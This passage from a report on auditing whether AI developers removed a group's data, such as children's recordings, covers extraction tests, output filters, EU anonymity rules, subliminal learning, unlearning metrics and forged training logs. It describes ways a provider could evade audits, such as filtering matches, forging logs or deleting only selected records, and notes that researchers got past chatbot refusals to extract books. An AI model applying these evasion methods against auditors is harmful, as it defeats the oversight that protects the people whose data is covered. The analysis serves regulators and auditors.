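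As with the test accounts, the auditor has to divide the limit from the clean results by the detection rate to get an upper limit on the residual share. Here the detection rate is the extraction rate, the share of used records that the prompts can bring out. If the rate for children's messages were 2.57%, as for the Wikipedia passages, the auditor could conclude from 3,000 clean results that at most about 4% of the messages remain. If the rate were 0.1%, all of them could remain. Messages that appear only once may well have a rate that low.

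Adults' messages can serve as the comparison, as the adults' test accounts did for planted records. If the same kind of prompt extracts 50 of 3,000 adults' messages and none of the children's, that is evidence of removal, provided the children's messages would otherwise be as easy to extract.

A company can also prepare for this kind of audit by running the extraction tests itself, deleting or blocking only the children's messages that come out, and keeping the rest in its training data. An auditor who ran the same tests would then find nothing.

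### Models behind a filter

An auditor who tests a commercial chatbot usually tests more than the model. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, and a separate filter may block replies that match protected text.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more without supplying further text. They counted only matching passages of at least 100 words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied directly, and the researchers recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book from them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first. After getting past the refusals, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude and 4.0%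 from GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1's figure is low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues caution that it may still have memorised the rest. It sometimes answered a request that it had refused earlier. An auditor who records a refusal as "no match" is therefore measuring the safeguard. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a page about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. An auditor should record such a reply as a blocked test.

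The researchers extracted more than 94% of three other books from Claude, but for most combinations of model and book they extracted 10% or less. For two books, they extracted nothing from any model. One was a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting data, and was included as a control. The other was *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. None of the four models continued its opening correctly. The test gave the same result for both novels, although only the 2012 one could have been in the training data.

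A filter can hide a failure to comply with a removal order. If a company trained a chatbot on children's messages and then blocked replies that repeat them, the auditor would find nothing. The filter might itself be evidence against the company, because it needs the messages, or fingerprints of them, to recognise them. The auditor should ask where the comparison list came from, and should also ask to test the model without the filter, which usually requires the company's cooperation.

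### The European test for anonymous models

In Europe, a clean extraction audit can help a company show that its model is anonymous. Companies have a strong reason to want that status because the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out the conditions for anonymity in December 2024 in response to questions from Ireland's regulator.

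Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training data directly from the model must be "insignificant". So must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not. Both requirements apply to every person concerned and take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider the cost, the time and the available technology.

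The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". A message that comes out once in 10,000 tries might seem safe in a company's internal tool but could reach many strangers through a chatbot with millions of users. Regulators decide case by case, and the EDPB accepts that they may require different levels of testing for internal and public models.

Regulators should look at how many tests the company ran, how often it ran them, and how good they were. The EDPB's examples include membership inference and attempts to infer a person's attributes, make the model repeat its training data, or reconstruct records from the model. It warns that passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

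The company should also document where its data came from, including web addresses, and what it did to keep personal data out or make people harder to identify from it. The file should contain its risk assessments, any advice from its data protection officer, and a record of who tested the model, how, and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from this file that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, as in Scenario A for radioactive sites, where surveyors assume a site fails until measurements show otherwise.

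The EDPB also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, and notes that measures applied to outputs, such as filters, may do nothing to stop someone with that access from extracting data.

But a company can pass this test without removing anybody's records. The EDPB discusses a company that unlawfully trains a model on personal data, then makes the model anonymous before using it. If the company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the regulation does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not change that. The regulator can still act on the original breach. For the voice assistant, this means a chatbot trained on all the children's messages could pass, as long as nobody could get information about any of the children out of it.

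Conversely, the company could retrain the chatbot without any children's messages and still fail the anonymity test because the chatbot gives out an adult customer's phone number. The test covers everyone in the training data, not just the group named in a removal order.

Meeting the EDPB's test can make a removal order harder to check. If a model resists both extraction and membership inference, an outside auditor will find almost no trace of the group's records, whether the provider removed them or trained on all of them.

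## If every record is deleted, does the group's influence go too?

Suppose the voice-assistant company finds all 2 million children's recordings, deletes them, and retrains its speech model from scratch on the other 98 million. The new model meets the retraining standard, but it will still understand many children's requests because models generalise, as the first section explained.

The group's influence can remain after all its records are deleted because other people's records contain the same patterns, other people write about the group, and a new model can learn from the outputs of an old one.

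### Other people's records

Researchers have measured this most directly with text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a language model and collected 50-token passages from its training data that it could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted those passages and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

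The deletion had removed only exact copies. Some passages survived as near-duplicates or in shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that any model could continue. When the researchers also deleted text that shared a shorter run of tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo 2 1B, replacing every training text that contained any of 1,000 memorised sequences. The retrained model still completed a significant share of them.

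The first model had already memorised these passages, so there were probably more copies of them than there would be of a child's message. But the result means that even a long match in an extraction audit doesn't show that the provider kept the group's copy.

A record can also be about the group without coming from it. If a father says "play Leo's dinosaur song, he's home sick from school", the recording is an adult's, so an order about children's recordings doesn't cover it. An order to remove Irish residents' posts would leave what British and American people wrote about Ireland.

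Bogen and colleagues describe how a model can expose someone whose data the provider has removed. In their example, a company retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then tells the model a few facts about the person, such as their age and address, and the model correctly infers something about their health. When a whole group's records are deleted, the most similar people left are those just outside the group, such as 18-year-olds when the group is everyone under 18.

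### What a new model can inherit from an old one

Developers often train a new model partly on the outputs of an older one, a technique called distillation. Suppose the company uses its old chatbot to write a million conversations between an assistant and a seven-year-old, then deletes the real children's transcripts and trains a new chatbot on the invented ones. The new training data contains no child's record, but it still contains much of what the old chatbot learned from children.

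An order that mentions only records would allow this. An order that also covers "affected work product", like Everalbum's, might not. In this example, a reviewer who read the invented conversations would at least notice that they were about children. An experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025 suggests that inheritance can happen when the outputs look unrelated to the trait. They called it subliminal learning, and it works as follows:

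1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on those lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before, even though the word "cat" appears nowhere in its new training data. A reviewer who checked every line would find no sign of the preference.

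The effect is fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. With an add-on of the right size, a student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. The effect was weak or absent with much smaller or larger add-ons, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

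The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Training and testing had both used a standard opening instruction that names the model, Qwen. When the researchers left out that instruction during testing, the wolf figure fell to 12.9%. They found no subliminal learning in another model, Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked on only one of four models and failed for more complex ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans", though the paper also develops a more robust method.

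Some evidence does support the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found strong transfer through number sequences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and ruled out the fine-tuning procedure as the cause. In its experiments, random numbers and gibberish passed on a preference better than medical text did.

None of these experiments tested a removal order. The teacher's trait came from an instruction to love an animal, not from a group's records. The student also started as the same model as the teacher, whereas a company that retrains from scratch starts with random parameters. So the hidden route is only a reason for caution. The invented conversations are the bigger worry because their influence isn't subtle. An order meant to remove a group's influence has to cover what the old model wrote as well as the group's records.

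### Measuring a group's influence on the data

If deleting every record can leave some influence behind, a regulator might try to define that influence and order the company to reduce it. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) proposes a definition based on two distributions, one for the group's records and one for everyone else's. After some deletions, the remaining data must be far from the group's distribution and close to everyone else's.

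They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average extra loss from predicting records of one kind with a model fitted perfectly to another kind. The edited data pass if

distance from the group's records to the edited data ≥ α

distance from everyone else's records to the edited data ≤ ε

The regulator would choose α, which sets how much of the group's influence must be removed, and ε, which limits the damage to everyone else.

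A simple case shows how this behaves. Let each recording be a single number, such as a scaled measure of the speaker's pitch. Adults' numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0, children's follow one with mean 1, and both have a variance of 1. Children make up 20% of the data. A simple model summarises the whole dataset with one bell curve of the same width, centred on the overall mean m. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared gap between their means, so

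distance from the children = (1 − m)² / 2

distance from the adults = m² / 2

Before any removal, m is 0.2, so the distance from the children is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. If the company deletes every child's recording, m falls to 0 and the distance rises to 0.5.

α can't rise above 0.5 unless the company distorts the rest of the data. For α to reach 0.72, m would have to be −0.2, so the company would have to delete adults with high voices until the remaining adults no longer represented adults in general. The distance from the adults would then be 0.02, the same as before the company removed anything. For any α above 0.5, the smallest distance from the adults is (√α − √0.5)².

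*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a measure familiar to auditors: how well the best possible test could tell the edited data from the group's data at every false positive rate. In the example, an examiner receives one recording and must decide whether it came from the mixed data or from the children. At a 5% false positive rate, the best test recognises a child's recording about 20% of the time before removal and 26% after total deletion. The gain is small because children's and adults' recordings overlap so much here.

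Pandey and Kulkarni see a weakness in total deletion because a company could push the data further from the group by accepting a little damage to the rest of the data. That makes sense for toxic comments, where the aim is to get rid of the material, but it seems perverse for a removal order about people. Allouah and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a model trained on the edited data must predict the group's records worse than a model built for that group would, by at least α minus a correction. The further the company goes beyond total deletion, the worse its assistant will understand children, and a model that had never trained on a child's records would not satisfy the order.

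### Could most of the records stay?

The definition has another odd consequence, which Allouah and colleagues present as an advantage. Because it concerns the data as a whole, a company can come close to meeting it without deleting most of the group's records, by deleting the ones that shift the data furthest from everybody else's.

| What the company deletes, in the pitch example | m | Distance from the children | Distance from the adults |
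|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.0200 |
| Half of the children's recordings, at random | 0.111 | 0.395 | 0.0062 |
| The half of the children's recordings least like an average adult's | 0.033 | 0.467 | 0.0006 |
| All of the children's recordings | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

Deleting a selected half of the children's recordings achieves 82% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for a random half. To reach 82% by deleting at random, the company would have to delete about 86% of the recordings.

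Allouah and colleagues report savings of up to 72%, but that figure comes from artificial numbers like these. On real data the savings were smaller:

| Data | Target | Unwanted records deleted at random | Unwanted records deleted by choice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, group close to the rest | Half the distance that total deletion gives | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| Photographs, removing cats | Half the accuracy on cats | 80% | 50% | 38% |
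| Text messages, removing spam | Half the share of spam detected | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Online comments, removing those with common swear words | Half the share of such comments detected | 100% | 85% | 15% |

In Pandey and Kulkarni's analysis, choosing which records to delete gives a better guarantee than deleting at random only if the two groups are far enough apart and the company deletes at least about half of the unwanted records. In simulations by Allouah and colleagues, choosing helped most when the groups were close together. Both results can be right, because one compares guaranteed bounds and the other measured outcomes, but a company couldn't rely on the benefit in advance.

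Deleting 18% of the group's records would not satisfy a removal order like the ones described in this report. The residual share would be 82%, and each of those recordings belongs to a child whose data the company had no right to keep. The children whose recordings stay would be those who sound most like adults, which has nothing to do with whether their parents agreed. A chatbot could also repeat one of these children's messages word for word, because a safe average distance does not limit what a model memorises.

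The hard part is identifying the group's records, and the company still has to do that before it can rank them. Once it has a list, deleting everything on it is easy. Deleting fewer records helps mainly with unlearning methods that take more work for each record they remove, which is the reason Pandey and Kulkarni give for studying it. A company that retrains from scratch gains nothing by leaving records in.

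### What removal does to behaviour

Removing enough data can make a lasting difference to what a model can do, at least for some subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents by dropping any that contained at least two terms from a list.

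The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-answer questions about the subject, and about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens about the subject, they resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

But the experiment filtered out documents by topic, whereas a removal order deletes data according to whom it came from. An order about children deletes all their recordings, including those asking a smart speaker for songs, jokes and the weather, which adults ask for too.

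Filtering worked on precise scientific facts, but it had not worked reliably in other researchers' attempts to prevent toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works better on precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than on behaviour that a model can produce without such knowledge. A group's way of speaking or its tastes seem closer to the second kind, because traces of them are spread over everyone's records. If so, deleting the group's own records will do much less than the biology filter did. Making a model ignorant of a group would also require deleting what others wrote about it, which would probably mean discarding a lot of text that the order doesn't cover.

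The filtered models could also answer questions on the missing subject when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Similarly, a smart speaker that has never trained on a child's voice may still receive plenty of information about the child who is talking to it.

Experiments that leave out a group of people show a smaller effect. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained programs to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays, some using only men's images and some using the same number of women's. Programs that had never trained on women's X-rays did consistently worse on them than programs that had, but could still diagnose women because pneumonia, for example, looks similar in women and men.

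The women in this experiment got worse diagnoses because their data were missing, and a removal order could do the same to the people it protects. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) finds that deleting a given share of a disadvantaged group's records added more bias and reduced accuracy more than deleting the same share of the advantaged group's.

*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) presents a benchmark for cases where most deletion requests come from one group. It requires the model to act as if the data had never existed, and the deletions to leave no bias against the group. The X-ray results suggest that these goals conflict, because a program never trained on women's images would be biased against women.

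Suppressing a group in a finished model can shift errors onto another group. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to label each celebrity photo as a young woman, young man, old woman or old man. They then tried to make the model forget young women.

The simplest method blanked out the "young woman" caption, so the program could never choose it. Across three versions of CLIP, accuracy on young women fell from 97% or more to zero. Accuracy on old women rose by 61 to 71 percentage points, presumably because the program had been calling many of them young and now had only one caption for women. Young men were hardly affected. In one version, average accuracy on the three remaining groups rose from 54.5% to 78.6%, which a company could report as an improvement even though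 the program now mislabelled every young woman.

A different method subtracted the features typical of young women from every picture. The model still recognised 64% to 71% of the young women, and its average accuracy on the other groups fell to between 33% and 38%.

Haruna and colleagues removed no training data and had no retrained model for comparison, so their experiment can't show what real removal would do. The forced choice between captions also guaranteed that the young women's faces would get some other label. The experiment does show that the side effects of suppression depend on which groups the model represents as similar, and an order that requires checks on only the named group would miss them.

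### Two ways for a behavioural audit to go wrong

An auditor without the training data can't reliably tell whether the company removed children's recordings by testing how well the new model understands children. A model that understands them badly may still have been trained on their recordings, and one that understands them well may not have been.

A model that no longer uses a group's data may still perform well on that group. If the old speech model recognized 92% of children's requests and the new one recognizes 88%, the auditor can't tell whether the company kept some of the children's recordings or whether training on adults' recordings is enough to reach 88%. To find out, the auditor would need to compare the new model with one retrained without any children's recordings.

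A model's performance on a group can also stay about the same when it trains on less of that group's data. Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on either sex between models trained only on that sex and models trained on an even mix. A difference appeared only at lower shares, such as 25%. If a company started with only women's X-rays and replaced half of them with men's, an auditor would see no significant change in the women's results.

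*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) studies this sensitivity more generally by fine-tuning models on data in which a group's share varies from 0% to 100%. It finds that performance tends to depend more on that share when the model represents the group more separately from others. An auditor could check for that separation first and skip the behavioural test if the model hardly distinguishes the group's records from others, as might happen with residents of neighbouring countries.

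A model that still uses a group's data may perform poorly on that group. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model performed worse on women than on men in all three datasets studied, although women's X-rays were in the training data. Patients over 65 made up 11.9% of one dataset, but the model's specificity for them, the share of people without a disease whom it correctly cleared, was only 10%. An auditor who took poor performance as a sign that data had been removed would wrongly conclude that the model no longer used the older patients' X-rays.

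A company can also make a model perform badly on a group on purpose. In the CLIP experiment, blanking one caption reduced accuracy on young women to zero without removing any photos. Total failure on a group looks more like blocked answers than removed data, as when a chatbot refuses every question, because the X-ray programs trained without women could still diagnose them.

### Should an order name the data or the behaviour?

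Some people who want a group's data removed care mainly about what the model does. They don't want a chatbot to reveal a child's address, or a company to infer someone's health from records of people like them. Deleting the group's records may not prevent either. An order could instead prohibit specific behaviour, such as a smart speaker estimating a customer's age from their voice or a chatbot giving out a private person's contact details.

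Such an order has practical advantages. Nobody has to work out which of a billion records belong to the group, the problem that defeated attempts to clean up Clearview's database. An outsider can test the behaviour with volunteers and ordinary queries. The company doesn't have to retrain the model, and children don't get a worse assistant because of an order meant to protect them. For some harms, such as a correctly guessed phone number, it is also the only kind of order that would help.

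The main reply is that consent concerns the use of the data, whatever effect that use has. If a company trained on a child's recording that it took without a parent's permission, it had already done wrong. It would be strange to excuse the company because the recording made no measurable difference. The FTC ordered Everalbum to destroy its models without first asking it to show how its users' photos had changed them.

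An effect-based standard would also favour the largest companies. Suppose children make up 2% of the data in the pitch example, as they do in the voice assistant's case, instead of 20%. With every recording still in place, m is 0.02 and the distance from the children is 0.98²/2, or 0.480. Total deletion would give 0.5. If the regulator accepted 95% of the maximum, the company would comply without deleting anything. The same would be true of any group that is small enough compared with the rest of the data, and almost every group is small in a dataset scraped from the whole web.

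Behavioural orders are also easier to satisfy in form only, since a filter might be enough and the provider could tune it to the auditor's questions. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing outputs would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly requires a company to remove records from its training data, but may be enough where the law regulates outputs.

The consent argument has limits when applied to finished models. Researchers often read Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, as covering models as well as stored records, but Bogen and colleagues note that this is still disputed. They think that destroying a whole model because one person asked would probably go too far, since it was also trained on thousands of other people's data. That objection is weaker for a group, because removing two million children's data can justify a retraining run that removing one child's data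 could not, and the company has to retrain only once.

The consent argument seems stronger for the orders in this report, because the complaints were mostly that companies had collected, kept or shared data without permission. A data-based order addresses that directly. If a regulator is also worried about what a model does, it should set a separate duty for that, with its own test. The voice-assistant company would then have to remove the children's recordings and also stop its speaker from guessing customers' ages. The auditor could test the second duty by having children and adults ask the speaker the same questions and comparing its answers, without seeing the training data.

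## What can an auditor with inside access establish?

Every test so far examines a model's behavior from outside. A regulator or a court's expert can sometimes demand more, such as the model's parameters, its versions from before and after the removal, the training data and the training logs. The parameters can't prove that a record was absent from the training data, even though all of training's effect on the model ends up in them.

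### Two datasets, one model

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that different datasets can lead to the same parameters. Each training step applies the average of the changes that the records in the batch would make on their own. Many different batches have nearly the same average, so a provider could fake a removal as follows:

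1. Keep the log of the original training run, which lists the batch for each step and includes checkpoints, meaning saved copies of the parameters.
2. Find every step whose batch contained a record that the order covers.
3. Search the remaining data for a batch that would have changed the parameters in nearly the same way, and write that batch into the log instead.

A developer can leave the model unchanged but alter its training log to describe a run without the group's records, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. An auditor who repeats any step with the batch in the altered log will get nearly the logged result.

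Large batches make forging easier because averages over many records vary less. Let b be the number of records in a batch and σ² the variance of the changes that individual records would make. The probability that a batch's average change is at least ε away from the overall average is at most

σ² / (b × ε²)

If σ is 1 and ε is 0.1, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 records and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two batches each within ε of the overall average are within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other.

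Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, removing one image at a time from the log. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step ended about 0.000001 away from the original parameters. The distance stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

If an auditor accepted any model whose parameters could have come from the permitted data alone, a provider could pass without removing anything, because training that includes the group's data can produce the same parameters. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can only check whether the provider ran a suitable removal algorithm, since the parameters alone don't show which procedure produced them.

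### How hard is forging in practice?

An auditor who replays a genuine log won't get exactly the same parameters, because computer chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. So the auditor has to tolerate a small error, and a forger can try to stay within that tolerance.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the replay errors for honest and forged training logs on four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. At standard numerical precision, honest replays differed from the log by at most about 0.000001. Replacing a whole batch using the known forging methods produced errors at least 10,000 times as large. With one lower-precision number format, which makes honest replays noisier, the forging errors were still about 100 times as large as the honest ones.

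Replacing a single record in a batch sometimes worked much better. The error ranged from about the size of an honest one to nearly 100,000 times that size. Records the model already predicted well were the easiest to replace, because they hardly changed the parameters. But a forger has to replace a record every time training used it, including early on, when the model still predicted it badly.

An order about a whole group should be much harder to evade this way. For the voice assistant, a batch of 1,000 recordings would contain about 20 from children, with about a 1 in 600 million chance of containing none. The company would have to forge nearly all of the 100,000 steps in one pass over the data, replacing about 20 recordings in each. Suliman and colleagues found that the error grows quickly with the share of the batch that the forger replaces. The argument about large batches also assumes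 that the remaining records come from the same distribution as the removed ones, but adults' recordings differ from children's.

These results cover small networks and known forging methods, so better forging methods may exist. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that replacing a record with a very different one can leave a model nearly unchanged, but the proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a different batch of valid records that gives exactly the same change to the model may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

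The auditor also has to set a tolerance that allows for differences between chips. On the handwriting network, honest replays differed by about 0.00000001 on the same type of chip and by up to 0.000001 on a different type. An auditor who measured replay error only on their own chip could reject an honest company that had trained on another. The replay error was zero with the original hardware and software and settings that fix the order of calculations, so an auditor using the provider's own setup could require an exact match.

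### Comparing the model before and after

When a provider changes a model to remove a group's influence, an auditor can look for the effect by comparing the model before and after the change. *TAPE* (Wang, Liu and Tian, 2025) tests both versions on the same records and subtracts one set of outputs from the other. A separate program then tries to reconstruct the removed records from the differences. If the reconstructions resemble the real records, the change to the model probably involved those records.

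To train this program, the person who requested the removal estimates how the original model's parameters would change without each of their records, then uses the resulting imitation models as training examples. In one experiment with small photographs, the method was right 97% of the time about whether the provider had removed 20 images. On another dataset, it was right 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested removals of at most 100 records, and the method became less reliable as the number grew, so it is far from being able to check the removal of 2 million recordings.

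*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that checks on outputs alone, including TAPE, can pass a model whose internals are unchanged. It proposes inspecting the internals with a method called Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV).

As a picture passes through an image classifier, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation. The auditor runs both versions of the model on the removed records, on an equal number of retained records, and on a reference set. When the provider was told to remove individual records, the retained ones come from the same classes. For each removed or retained record, RUV measures four changes:

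- **Activation:** how much the set of internal units that respond most strongly to the record has changed.
- **Position:** how far the direction of the record's representation has turned.
- **Neighbours:** how many of the reference records closest to it have been replaced by others.
- **Support:** how far the record has fallen in a ranking of how closely records sit to others of their class.

Any update to a model moves many representations, so RUV subtracts the average change in the retained records from the average change in the removed ones. It then shuffles the labels "removed" and "retained" many times to learn how large a difference would arise by chance. RUV accepts the provider's claim only if the difference clearly exceeds that level on at least two of the four measures.

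RUV's null hypothesis is that nothing special happened to the removed records. A pass is therefore positive evidence, as recommended in the first section, but only that the provider did something to those records. The table shows the results of retraining a model after removing only part of the data the request covered. "Class" means all the pictures in one category, and "individual records" means a random 10% of the data.

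| Share of the request carried out | Residual share | Class removals accepted | Individual-record removals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 75% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 25% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 0% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

A provider that kept a quarter of the records would usually pass. RUV can expose a provider that did nothing or very little, but it can't enforce a limit like 1%.

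Across three image datasets and six removal methods, RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of a whole class or one person's identity, and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual records. It rejected more than 99% of the fakes that passed the output checks and at least 93% of models from which the provider had removed the wrong records.

Neither accuracy figure applies directly to a group such as children. A speech model sorts sounds into words, not speakers into ages, so children are not one of its classes. The individual records in the experiments were a random sample, whereas children's recordings resemble each other. Any further training on adults might also change the model's representations of children more than those of adults, which the auditor could mistake for removal. RUV has only been tested on image classifiers.

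The auditor also needs the exact list of removed records, the records themselves and the old model. If an order gives a company 30 days to delete all of these, the auditor has to make the comparison before the deadline. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the software running the models reports their internals accurately, and that the company has submitted the model it claims to have submitted.

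Some methods estimate how much of the data the provider removed. Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024), in *TruVRF*, measure how strongly the records that should have been removed would still change the parameters if training continued. They trained models on increasing amounts of the target data to learn how this effect depends on the number of records. Their estimates were off by 4.8% to 8.2%, which is accurate enough to catch a provider that removed only half of a group's records, but not one that left 1%.

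An auditor should also choose the tests before the provider runs any. Xue and colleagues cite research in which a model passed one check for removal and failed another, and they warn that providers may present only favorable results.

### Checking the training records

If an auditor can only check the procedure, the records of that procedure become the main evidence. The simplest record is a manifest, which lists every file in the training data. It usually includes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor with the hashes of the children's recordings could look them up in the manifest without keeping the recordings.

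A hash identifies only an exact copy, so the auditor would miss a recording that the company had trimmed or compressed. The company also writes the manifest, and nothing in the manifest shows that it lists the data the model was trained on.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to make that connection. The provider gives the auditor a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then makes four checks:

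1. **The start and the order.** The provider has to compute a number, called a seed, from the hashes of all the records, and use it to generate the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one record changes both. The provider therefore can't pick batches to suit itself, as a forger has to.
2. **The fit between data and checkpoints.** A model predicts records especially well just after training on them. The auditor tests for this effect at every checkpoint using 1% of the data. If the provider invented a checkpoint, the effect is missing.
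3. **Sudden jumps.** An unusually large change in the parameters between two checkpoints suggests training that the provider did not report.
4. **Replay.** The auditor repeats the training between some pairs of checkpoints and compares the results with the transcript.

The first check would also expose the case marked "arguable" in the first section's table. If the voice-assistant company started from its old model instead of random parameters, the first checkpoint would not match the parameters generated from the seed.

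Two other papers propose replay for related purposes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) would use it to enforce rules on large training runs. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a public trust that would supply training data and use replay to check that developers had trained on nothing else. The trust could run the check itself, confidentially, or use outside experts legally bound to secrecy. A court could appoint an expert on similar terms.

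### What a spot check can catch

The new tests by Choi and colleagues took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run, not counting replay. Their main model, with 124 million parameters, had 18 stretches of training between checkpoints, so replaying one stretch took about another 5.6%. The second check also worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, and the effect was clearer in larger ones.

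Replay detected unreported data when Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5% more of a different kind. But they acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, and so can't yet detect copyright violations.

The same weakness matters for a removal order. Suppose the voice assistant's training run has 1,000 stretches of 100,000 recordings each, and the company secretly trained on all the children's recordings. If it spread them evenly across the stretches, replaying one might be enough to detect them. But they would make up only 2% of each stretch, which is less than the smallest addition in the experiments.

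If the company instead packed the children's recordings into 20 stretches, an auditor who replayed 10 stretches at random would have an 18% chance of replaying at least one of them. A 95% chance would require replaying about 140 stretches, or 14% of the run. Sudden jumps in the parameters might help the auditor find these stretches sooner.

If the company had kept only 1% of the children's recordings, all 20,000 would fit into one of the 1,000 stretches. The auditor would have to replay 950 stretches for a 95% chance of including that one. Routinely repeating whole training runs isn't realistic. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

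Replay is more useful when combined with a search of the data. If an honest company overlooked some children's recordings, they would still be in the dataset it declares, so the auditor could find them by sampling that dataset or looking them up. A search can't find recordings that a dishonest company left out of the declared dataset, but replay can catch large omissions. Replay therefore helps check that the provider handed over the data it really used, which the elusion samples described earlier depend on. Small, deliberate omissions remain hard to detect.

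These checks require the provider to save seeds and checkpoints during training, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. Many existing models therefore can't be checked this way. But a regulator that orders a company to retrain a model can also require it to keep a transcript of the new run.

Replay also requires the company to give the auditor access to its data, code and parameters, and the auditor needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. The first check doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which developers often use in the final stages of training a chatbot. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own scored outputs, so the provider can't list the data in advance.

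### Proving the removal with cryptography

Cryptography could let a company prove that it followed the procedure without showing anyone its data. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol for this. It relies on a type of mathematical proof that a computer program ran correctly, which an auditor can check without seeing the program's private inputs. The protocol works as follows:

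1. The company and its users agree on a training program and a removal program.
2. The company publishes hashes of its model, its training set and a list of removed records, which is empty at first. It can't later swap in a different dataset without changing the hash.
3. The company proves that the training program, run on the dataset behind the published hash, produced the model behind the published hash.
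4. When someone asks for deletion, the company runs the removal program and moves the record from the training set to the removed list. It publishes new hashes and proves that it made the change correctly and that no record is on both lists.
5. The company gives the person a short proof that their record is on the removed list. Because the two lists don't overlap, the record can't be in the training set.

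The company must provide similar proofs with every later update, so it can't add the same record back to the training data. The removal program can retrain the model fully or use an approximate method. If it uses an approximate method, the proof shows only that the company ran the agreed program, not that the program removed the record's influence.

The experiments used very small models, each trained for three passes over 100 records of 10 numbers. The simplest, linear regression, predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of a record's numbers.

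| Model | Time to prove the training | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network with 2 hidden units | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network with 4 hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

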